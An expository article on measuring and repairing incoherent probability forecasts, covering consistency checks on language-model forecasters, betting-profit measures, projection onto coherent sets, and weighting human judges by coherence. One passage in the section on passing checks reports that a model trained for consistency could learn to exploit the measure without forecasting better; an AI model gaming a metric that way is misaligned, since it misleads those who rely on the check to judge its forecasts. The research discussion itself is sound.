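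So a constant forecaster who knows nothing passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect that passing many different checks at once is hard without a consistent picture of the world. The "but" check, one of the three that this forecaster fails, also reveals the shift towards 0.5 found in people's probabilities. That shift cancels out in the and-or check.

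### Measuring violations by betting profit

A bettor who can buy any number of tickets at fixed prices can make unlimited money from any inconsistency, so profit can measure incoherence only if something limits the bets. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker that starts from the forecaster's probabilities and changes its prices as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from p to q earns the bettor log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. One of these is always a loss, so the bettor can't guarantee a profit by trading on a single event. But if the prices of several related events are incoherent, the bettor can move them so that the total is positive whatever happens. The measure of incoherence is the largest total the bettor can guarantee.

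For an event with stated probability a, and its opposite with stated probability b, this has an exact formula:

profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With prices of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the bettor makes a profit of 0.043. The bettor lowers the price of rain to 0.604 and the price of no rain to 0.396. If it rains, the bettor loses 0.147 on the first market and gains 0.190 on the second. If it stays dry, the bettor gains 0.277 on the first and loses 0.234 on the second. The profit is the same in both cases, apart from rounding.

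Because of the logarithm, the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the first gives a profit of 0.010 and the second 0.057. This suits forecasts of rare events, where the difference between 0.01 and 0.11 matters a great deal. Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01, so that forecasts don't fail just because they vary by a percentage point or two between runs. When a statement and its negation both have probabilities near 0.5, this threshold corresponds to a total of about 1.1.

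They also used a statistical measure. It treats the forecaster as if it had estimated each probability by counting outcomes in 400 simulated futures, and counts a failure when the mismatch is too large for chance to explain. The two measures have similar thresholds. For negation, a forecaster that gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.59 just passes the statistical test.

Failures were common by either measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional checks on questions from forecasting sites.

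### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Since the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues could test whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Betting profit, forecasting sites | Betting profit, news | Statistical, forecasting sites | Statistical, news |
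|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
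| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks did well in every column. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations by betting profit were the three that the constant forecaster fails. This may be because a check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything is unlikely to separate good forecasters from bad ones. But the pattern is weaker on the other set of questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20 by the same measure.

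These correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested 15 set-ups, most of them the same few models with and without written reasoning, and excluded any that scored worse than always answering 0.5. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.97, and one of −0.36 would have an interval of about −0.75 to 0.21. Even with that uncertainty, the correlation for conditional probabilities would be strong, but the negative correlations could easily be noise. The correlation for expected evidence also rises from 0.20 to 0.77 on the same forecasts when only the measure changes, which is another reason to be cautious about individual correlations.

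The correlation could also arise because stronger models are better at everything, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of it. For comparison, they used the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. These had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined betting measure correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, and the statistical one more strongly still. Consistency may therefore carry some information beyond general ability, but this sample is too small to establish that.

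The cause of the correlation matters to someone who has one model and wants to know which of its answers to distrust, though it hardly matters to someone choosing between two models. Potash's finding that larger residuals went with larger errors within every model is the better evidence for judging a single model's answers.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 tuples built from 900 questions that resolve by the start of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning, failed 49% of the negation checks on this set and 66% of the conditional ones. Developers can use the set to compare models years before anyone can score the forecasts. Seeing the questions in training doesn't give a model the answers, but a developer could still train a model to be consistent on these tuples. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest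 keeping part of any future set secret.

### One measure for a whole list of events

A small check tests only one rule, so it can miss a contradiction that involves more events. Andrews and Sarkar instead fix a list of events and search for the best Dutch book against all the stated probabilities together.

Their calculation uses the 0/1 table of events (rows) and possible outcomes (columns). Let Mᵢⱼ be the entry for event i in column j, and let pᵢ be the stated probability. The bettor stakes bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is

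profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is what the bettor gains in column j, the minimum picks out the worst column, and the last condition limits the total stake to 1. A computer solves this as a linear program by finding the largest t for which some set of stakes gains at least t in every column.

This profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent list, measured by the largest change to any one probability. If a coherent list q were correct, the bettor's average gain would be Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which can't exceed the largest gap between a qᵢ and its pᵢ because the total stake is at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average gain, so it can't exceed this gap either. That holds for every coherent list, so the profit is at most the distance to the nearest one. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory,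 shows that the bettor can reach this limit.

The stock forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 illustrate both sides of the equation. With one ticket on each event, the bettor made 0.0334. With a total stake of 1, the bettor places a third on each event and earns 0.0111. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by the same 0.0111 makes the forecasts coherent, since 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, apart from rounding. A profit of 0.0111 therefore means that at least one probability is off by at least 1.1 percentage points.

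Adding events to the list can raise this measure but never lower it, because the bettor can always ignore the new events. So profits are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Large differences between models

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

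The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021, of which rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so its typical list of probabilities was about 20 percentage points away from coherence. The profits differed by a factor of almost 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

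The arithmetic of the Brier score explains part of this contrast. Stock returns are hard to predict, so even the best possible forecasts would score badly. A forecast that is 0.01 away from the best probability adds only 0.0001 to that unavoidable expected score for the event, and one that is 0.2 away adds 0.04. Betting profit starts from zero and grows in proportion to the gap rather than its square.

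The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations in one respect, because it comes from 15 models that all answered the same questions. However, some of the models' training data may have included the actual returns. Memorized returns would make a model's answers both accurate and coherent, which would raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

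Andrews and Sarkar then added questions about two stocks jointly to their test of GPT-OSS-120B, and the profit measure rose by 0.0024 on average. Since extra events can only raise this measure, they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the linked sets, four joint events made up all the ways in which one single-stock event could happen. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events. The model did worse on the linked sets, where its answers had more ways to conflict. Profit was 0.0010 higher for those sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

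Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes to every question. Most of the notes raised profit significantly, even one saying that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A likely reason for the gut-feeling note's effect is that it accompanied questions about opposite events. If a model moves both answers towards 0.7, they no longer add up to 1.

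Adding useful information to the prompt did not reliably improve coherence either. It improved when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had fallen into each range, but got worse when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself or included a news headline about the company. A betting profit therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the other 14 models would rank in the same order under different prompts.

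The method works equally well for events in the distant future. For daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the model's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

### Asking questions separately or together

A large forecasting test, Prophet Arena, seems to contradict these results. In it, language models forecast live events from a prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' logical consistency was largely mature. When exactly one of several outcomes had to occur, every model's probabilities added up to 1, within a tolerance, in over 99% of cases. When one outcome implied another, as bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 implies that it ends above $200,000, the models put the probabilities in the right order between 90.1% and 99.9% of the time.

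The question format probably explains much of the difference. The Prophet Arena prompt lists all the outcomes of an event, and the model gives all their probabilities in one reply. If five teams are competing for one title, the model can therefore make their probabilities consistent with each other. The prompt also includes current market prices, which traders tend to keep roughly consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Progress in the models is not a good explanation for the difference, since Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models than Yang and colleagues did.

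The two tests also measure different things. Prophet Arena's scores record whether a rule holds, not how badly it fails, and they cover only two simple rules. The stock forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 would pass its ordering test because each narrow range has a lower probability than the wide one. No one has asked the models Prophet Arena's questions one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the format. Tests with separate queries are the better guide for someone who asks one question in a fresh conversation.

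Prophet Arena also shows that a model's score on a coherence check can be a poor guide to its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for probabilities that add up to 1, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of any model, and worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5 to everything. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest score for correct ordering, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best model's 0.184.

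### Passing the checks without forecasting well

In these cases, nobody was trying to pass the checks. The risk grows when developers use a check as a target, because they can improve the score without improving the forecasts. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong Bayes' rule violations rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. With about 100 groups of paraphrases and 51 tests of Bayes' rule, the increases could be chance, but there was no sign that better consistency on one check improved the others. Paleka and colleagues saw a similar result when they used betting to correct forecasts, and they warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to exploit the measure.

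One defence is to make the checks hard to predict, for example by choosing them at random or by having a second model search for questions on which the first contradicts itself. This approach found the worst failures in Leela.

Another is to add a check on how a model changes its mind, as *Martingale Score* (2025) does. If a model starts at 0.7 and its reasoning predictably takes it to 0.8, it should have said 0.8 at the start. The score measures how well the starting probability predicts the change, and an ideal reasoner would score zero. But a model that answers 0.5 both before and after reasoning also passes this test.

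## Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

A failed consistency check shows that some of a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but anyone who has to act on the forecasts still needs coherent probabilities. The best-studied method changes the stated probabilities as little as possible to make them coherent. *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, by Osherson, Lane and colleagues, tested this on college students' estimates of the chances of weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the method found coherent probabilities close to them.

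### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, made this idea into a general rule, the coherent approximation principle. It is an optimization problem. The input is a list of events with a stated probability p̂ᵢ for each. The events can be simple ones or combinations such as "A and not B", and they can come from one judge or from many. The output is the coherent list p that minimizes

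Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)².

Exactly one coherent list is closest to the stated list, because the coherent set is convex and includes its boundary. The rule replaces the stated list with this closest list, called its projection.

The rain forecaster, who gave 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, is easy to repair by hand. If the new probability of rain is p, then no rain must get 1 − p, and the sum to minimize is

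(p − 0.7)² + (1 − p − 0.5)² = (p − 0.7)² + (0.5 − p)².

This is smallest halfway between 0.5 and 0.7, so the repaired pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The forecaster in effect estimated the chance of rain twice, once directly and once through the chance of no rain, and the projection averages the two estimates.

When a list of probabilities violates an inequality, the nearest coherent point usually lies on the face of the polytope that the inequality describes. Hess and Levine characterize these faces for general sets of events. In their weather example, the probabilities are 0.7 for warm, 0.6 for rainy and 0.2 for both. The sum of the first two may exceed the third by at most 1, but here the difference is 1.1. The shortest path to the face is perpendicular to it, so each number moves by a third of the 0.1 excess. Warm falls to 0.667, rainy falls to 0.567, and both rises to 0.233.

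### Why the total error always falls

Suppose f is the stated list, g is its projection, and v is the column of 0s and 1s for what actually happens. The total squared error of the stated list is its squared distance from v. Splitting the path from f to v at g gives

‖f − v‖² = ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − v‖² + 2(f − g)·(g − v).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, the angle at g between the directions to f and to v would be less than 90 degrees, and a short step from g towards v would lead closer to f. That step would stay inside the coherent set, because v belongs to the set and the set is convex. But then g would not be the nearest coherent list. It follows that

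‖g − v‖² ≤ ‖f − v‖² − ‖f − g‖².

So projection lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever happens. In the rain example, both probabilities move by 0.1, for a squared distance of 0.02. The total error falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. (These totals are twice the Brier scores, which average over the two forecasts.)

The guarantee covers only the total error. If it rains, the error on the rain forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16, because 0.7 was closer to the truth than 0.6. The total still falls because the error on "no rain" drops from 0.25 to 0.16.

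The election forecaster's 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5% both become 0.45. The total error falls in all three outcomes, but in two of them one of the forecasts gets worse:

| Outcome | Total error | Error on "at least 1%" | Error on "at least 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses, or wins by under 1% | 0.410 → 0.405 | 0.160 → 0.203 | 0.250 → 0.203 |
| Wins by 1% to under 5% | 0.610 → 0.505 | 0.360 → 0.303 | 0.250 → 0.203 |
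| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 → 0.605 | 0.360 → 0.303 | 0.250 → 0.303 |

The middle row shows that the gain can be much larger than the guaranteed 0.005.

The proof assumes only that v is coherent, so v could also be the list of true probabilities. Projection therefore also brings the stated list closer to the true probabilities, whatever they are. For example, the person who misreads a tenth of their memories gives, on average, 0.58 to an event and 0.22 to each of its four parts, when the true values are 0.60 and 0.15. Projection changes these to 0.64 for the event and 0.16 for each part. The total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.020 to 0.002, even though the estimate for the whole event gets worse.

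Very few repairs have this guarantee. Of the coherent pairs that could replace 0.7 and 0.5, only those with a probability of rain between about 0.588 and 0.608 have a lower total error whether or not it rains. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* also proves that once a list is coherent, no other list scores at least as well in every outcome.

### When the guarantee fails

The theorem allows the error on any single event to rise, so it doesn't guarantee a better forecast for a farmer who cares only about rain, or for someone who cares about some events more than others. If the final score counts one event three times as heavily as another, the projection must minimize a sum that uses the same weights.

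The distance also has to match the scoring rule for the repair to guarantee a better score. Under absolute error, the repair doesn't change the rain forecaster's total, which is 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't. Other scores can get worse. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. Projection subtracts 0.05 from each, which leaves the third candidate with a probability of zero. If that candidate wins, the total squared error still falls slightly, from 1.5125 to 1.505. But the total logarithmic score, which sums minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to each candidate's actual result, win or lose, rises from 4.6 to infinity.

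Mistakes about logic can do more damage. Suppose a forecaster gives two candidates 0.5 and 0.3 and leaves 0.2 for anyone else. An analyst who wrongly believes that no one else is running will change the pair to 0.6 and 0.4. If a third candidate wins, the total error rises from 0.34 to 0.52. The proof fails here because the analyst's table of possible outcomes omits the one that occurred. A program that relies on a language model to work out how questions are related can make the same mistake.

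Lists that mix conditional and ordinary probabilities are another exception, because their coherent set is not convex. For P(B), P(A given B) and P(A and B), the lists (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are both coherent, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is not, because P(A and B) would have to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The nearest coherent list may still be a sensible repair, but the proof no longer applies.

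### Squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are proper, but absolute error is not. Someone who believes 0.6 has an expected absolute error of 0.48 if they report 0.6 and 0.47 if they report 0.65.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* shows how to find the matching distance for any proper rule. Let φ(x) be minus the expected penalty of someone who believes x and reports x. Plotted against x, φ is a curve that bends upwards. The distance from y to x, called a Bregman divergence, is the gap at y between this curve and its tangent at x:

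d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

For squared error, φ(x) = x² − x and the divergence is (y − x)². For the logarithmic score, it is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hess and Levine use to measure incoherence:

d(y, x) = y log(y/x) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − x)).

If we measure distance by adding these up over the events, replacing the stated list x with the nearest coherent list y lowers the matching score in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that are not a sum of one penalty per event.

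Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, uses a different version, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no terms in 1 − y. When exactly one of the listed events must happen, minimizing it means dividing every probability by their sum. Squared distance instead adds the same amount to every probability, as long as none leaves the range from 0 to 1. The table compares the repairs of two forecasts for an event and its opposite:

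| Distance | 0.70 and 0.50 become | 0.02 and 0.90 become |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.600 and 0.400 | 0.060 and 0.940 |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler | 0.604 and 0.396 | 0.045 and 0.955 |
| Generalized Kullback–Leibler | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.022 and 0.978 |

Squared distance and the generalized divergence give nearly the same result for the first pair. For the second, squared distance triples the probability of a rare event, while the generalized divergence barely changes it. Dividing by the sum also never turns a positive probability into zero, so the third candidate in the earlier example would keep a probability of 0.043.

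The binary Kullback–Leibler repair already appeared in the betting measure of Paleka and colleagues. Their bettor corrected the forecaster's price for rain from 0.7 to 0.604 and made 0.043 whether or not it rained. The repair improves the logarithmic score by exactly that amount.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two lists matters. The formulas above put the coherent list first. Putting the stated list first instead turns the binary repair of 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.6 and 0.4. Pettigrew points out that only the coherent-first order guarantees greater accuracy, and takes this as a reason to prefer it.

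Someone who knows how the forecasts will be scored should use the distance that matches the scoring rule. Otherwise, the choice can depend on how the errors arose. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that if each stated number is a coherent probability plus independent noise of the same size, projecting by squared distance gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the coherent list that makes the stated numbers most probable. But people's repeated answers vary less near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. A stated 0.02 is then probably less noisy than a stated 0.50, so squared distance is likely to move the 0.02 too far.

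### Long lists of events

Projecting a list directly requires the 0/1 table of possible outcomes, and the number of columns doubles with each additional unrelated event. Thirty stocks that can each beat the market or not have over a billion possible outcomes. No known method is fast for every list, because even checking coherence can require solving a hard logic problem. If someone gives probability 1 to each of several complicated statements, the list is coherent only if the statements can all be true together. Osherson and Vardi showed that applying their principle is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as many problems that have no known fast method. Their program searched for approximate answers and took hours for a panel of a few dozen people.

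Predd and colleagues found a faster method, which relies on people usually judging simple events. Their algorithm puts related events into small groups, such as an event with its opposite, or "A and B" with A and B. It projects the first group onto its own coherent set, leaving all other probabilities unchanged, then does the same for the next group using the updated numbers. It cycles through the groups repeatedly. Each step involves at most three probabilities, so simple formulas are enough.

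Suppose a forecaster gives 0.70 to rain, 0.50 to no rain, 0.80 to wind and 0.65 to rain with wind. Lowering the first two equally so that they sum to 1 leaves rain at 0.60, below the probability of rain with wind. Fixing that conflict raises rain, so the first two again sum to more than 1, but by less than before. Wind stays at 0.80 throughout.

| Step | Rain | No rain | Rain with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
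| Stated | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| Rain and its opposite | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| Rain with wind, and its parts | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| Rain and its opposite | 0.613 | 0.388 | 0.625 |
| Rain with wind, and its parts | 0.619 | 0.388 | 0.619 |
| After many passes | 0.617 | 0.383 | 0.617 |

Each step is a projection, so it cannot increase the total squared error, whichever outcomes occur. A user can therefore stop after any step and have forecasts at least as accurate as the originals.

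The algorithm is faster than the full projection but lacks two of its properties. First, the final numbers are coherent within each group but not always as a whole. If A, B and C each have probability 0.5 and every pair has probability 0 of happening together, each group of three numbers is coherent. But the three events then exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.5. Second, the final list is not always the nearest one that satisfies all the groups. Predd and colleagues guarantee the nearest list only when every group's rule consists entirely of equations.

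They tested the algorithm on forecasts from 160 people in five earlier studies. The participants were students judging stocks or the economy, basketball fans judging two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judging house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which 24 combined two simpler events. The table shows the average Brier scores:

| Subject | As stated | Each person repaired separately | Plain average | All repaired together |
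|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts was guaranteed to improve these scores, so only the size of the improvement is informative. It ranged from 0.021 to 0.061, which is large because the participants were very incoherent. More coherent forecasters have less to gain, and projecting the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made them only slightly more accurate. Forecasts can improve a lot and still be poor. Even after their individual repairs, the people judging stocks scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5.

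A second measure is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Improvement on this measure is more informative, because the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Individual repair raised the difference in all five groups, for example from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. Repairing everyone's probabilities together raised it more than individual repair did for stocks, but gave a lower value than individual repair in the other four groups.

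The algorithm converged within ten passes and took about ten seconds for all 1,598 stock forecasts on a computer of the time. It was almost as accurate as the exact projection, with a Brier score of 0.273 for individual stock forecasters compared with 0.272.

### Combining several judges

Someone with forecasts from several judges usually wants a single list. Simply averaging them produces a coherent list only if every judge is coherent and answers every question, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out. Predd and colleagues give an example in which three judges are each coherent but skip different questions:

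| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |
| Second judge | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| Third judge | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Projection | 0.675 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The average makes "A and B" more likely than B alone. The coherent approximation principle handles this case without a special rule, because it finds the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared changes to all six numbers. The changes can also be weighted so that more credible judges' numbers move less, as in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*.

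If the judges are incoherent themselves, one can repair each of them and then average, average them and then repair the result, or do both at once by looking for the coherent list with the smallest average distance from the judges. With squared distance, averaging first is always the same as doing both at once, provided that everyone answers the same questions. For judges f₁, f₂, … with weights wₖ that sum to 1 and weighted average f̄,

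Σₖ wₖ‖g − fₖ‖² = ‖g − f̄‖² + Σₖ wₖ‖fₖ − f̄‖².

The last term doesn't depend on g, so the best coherent list is the one nearest to the average.

Repairing first can give a different result. Pettigrew's example has two flu experts, Amira and Benito, who are asked whether the next pandemic will start in 2019. Amira gives 0.5 to yes and 0.1 to no, and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Amira's opinion has a weight of 0.4 and Benito's 0.6. These are the combined probabilities of a pandemic in 2019:

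| Distance and kind of average | Repair, then average | Average, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, ordinary average | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Generalized Kullback–Leibler, ordinary average | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Generalized Kullback–Leibler, geometric average | 0.496 | 0.496 |

The geometric average raises each judge's probability to the power of that judge's weight, multiplies the results, and divides the products by their sum. In the middle row, the order of averaging and dividing by the total matters because Amira's two probabilities add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8. Averaging first gives more weight to the judge with the larger total, so Amira's effective weight falls from 0.4 to a third.

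Pettigrew proves that when exactly one of the events must happen, all three procedures agree for squared distance with ordinary averages, and for the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence with geometric averages. Pettigrew also proves that no other Bregman divergence that is a sum over events makes the procedures agree with either kind of average. Each of the others has its own matching average, which for binary Kullback–Leibler divergence means averaging log-odds.

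With squared distance, repairing before averaging is only guaranteed to give the same result as averaging before repairing if the coherence rule is an equation. Suppose one election forecaster gives the usual 0.40 and 0.50 and another gives 0.60 and 0.20, which is coherent. Their average, 0.50 and 0.35, needs no repair. Repairing the first forecaster's probabilities before averaging gives 0.525 and 0.325. Both results are coherent, so neither can be more accurate in every outcome. Repairing first scores better if the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%, and averaging first scores better otherwise. If the two lists were one model's answers to repeated queries, averaging first would make more sense, because the contradiction in the first list may be noise that averaging cancels.

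Pettigrew would like the procedures to agree because choosing between them would otherwise be arbitrary, though he accepts that the cause of the incoherence might sometimes justify one order over another. Two packages meet this requirement, one using ordinary averages and the other geometric averages. He has argued for ordinary averages on the grounds that if coherent judges are combined in any other way, there is an alternative that every judge expects to be more accurate. Geometric averages have the advantage that judges can update on new evidence before or after they are combined and the result is the same. Ordinary averages can also make events dependent when every judge considers them independent. If one judge gives two independent events probabilities of 0.2 each and another gives them 0.8 each, the averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both occurring, but independence would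 require 0.25.

Pettigrew leans towards squared distance because adding a redundant event to the list can change the answer under the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence. In his example, two other experts are both coherent. One gives 0.2 to a pandemic in 2019, 0.3 to one in 2020 and 0.5 to neither, and the other gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They also give the probability of a pandemic in either year, which is the sum of the first two. With equal weights, squared distance gives 0.7 for either year, with or without this fourth event. The generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.743 without it and 0.728 with it.

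Squared distance has a similar problem when judges skip questions. In an example from *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), exactly one of three events must happen. One judge gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The other gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and skips the third, which must be 0.2. If the second judge states this 0.2, the combined probability of the first event is 0.25. If not, it is 0.2625, because the first judge then supplies more of the numbers. Filling in the implied 0.2 before combining the judges removes this difference, while dividing each judge's total change by the number of questions answered only reduces it.

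Often, though, the stated answers don't determine the missing ones. A judge who says only that the first event has probability 0.5 could divide the remaining 0.5 between the other two in any way. The post suggests a rule that in this case gives 0.25 to each. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, later argued that the few existing methods for combining such judges' probabilities all have undesirable features.

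## Weighting human judges by how coherent they are

Pettigrew assigned the two flu experts weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but an organizer with real forecasters needs a basis for the weights. Track records are the obvious choice, though they take time to build and may not exist for a new subject. A quicker method is to weight judges by their consistency. The organizer asks each judge extra questions logically related to the main one, measures how far the answers lie from the coherent set, and gives less weight to judges whose answers lie further away. The version in Olson and Karvetski's *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (2013) needs only two extra judgments per question.

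Unlike projection, weighting does not guarantee greater accuracy. It helps only if people whose answers are more coherent also tend to know more about the subject.

### From incoherence to weights

Researchers in this field call the projection step coherentizing. The distance that a judge's probabilities have to move, written ι, measures the judge's incoherence:

ι = √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²),

where the pᵢ are the stated probabilities and the yᵢ the coherentized ones. Suppose an organizer wants to know whether candidate A will win an election, and also asks three judges whether candidate B will win and whether either A or B will. Only one candidate can win, so the first two probabilities should add up to the third.

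| Judge | Stated for A, B, A or B | Coherentized | ι |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80, 0.15, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.95 | 0 |
| Second | 0.60, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.087 |
| Third | 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.173 |

A plain average of the coherentized lists gives A a probability of 0.583. To favour the more coherent judges, the organizer multiplies each judge's numbers by a weight ω, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) compared three formulas for ω from earlier studies. Each has a parameter β that sets how severely to penalize incoherence.

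| Function | ω | Weights at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 1 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−βι) | 1, 0.92, 0.84 | 0.595 | 0.690 |
| Standardized linear difference | ((max ι − ι) / max ι)^β | 1, 0.50, 0 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Rank | (1 / rank)^β | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.659 | 0.800 |

Here max ι is the incoherence of the least coherent judge. With β = 0 all judges have equal weight, and with a very large β the most coherent judge gets effectively all the weight. The exponential function depends only on a judge's own incoherence, while the other two compare judges with each other and so can penalize small differences heavily. The linear function always ignores the least coherent judge, even one who is only slightly incoherent, and the rank function at β = 1 gives the second most coherent judge half the weight of the first, however close the two are.

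The extra questions have to account for the "fifty–fifty blip", people's habit of saying 0.5 to mean they have no idea. A test based on opposites would give full weight to a judge who answers 0.5 to everything. The election questions catch the habit, because 0.5 and 0.5 don't add up to 0.5. With the exponential function and β = 10, the judge's weight would be 0.06. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) tried several tests in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* and got better results when they left opposites out.

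### Intelligence analysts and the tribes of Zuma

An organizer who coherentizes, averages and weights the forecasts could gain accuracy at each step. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) measured the three gains separately with 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a man detained in a fictitious region with four tribes. They learned what share of the population belonged to each tribe, how common 12 traits were in each, and which of the traits the detainee had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the people in each of two tribes and 10% in each of the other two. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31 that he belongs to the four tribes.

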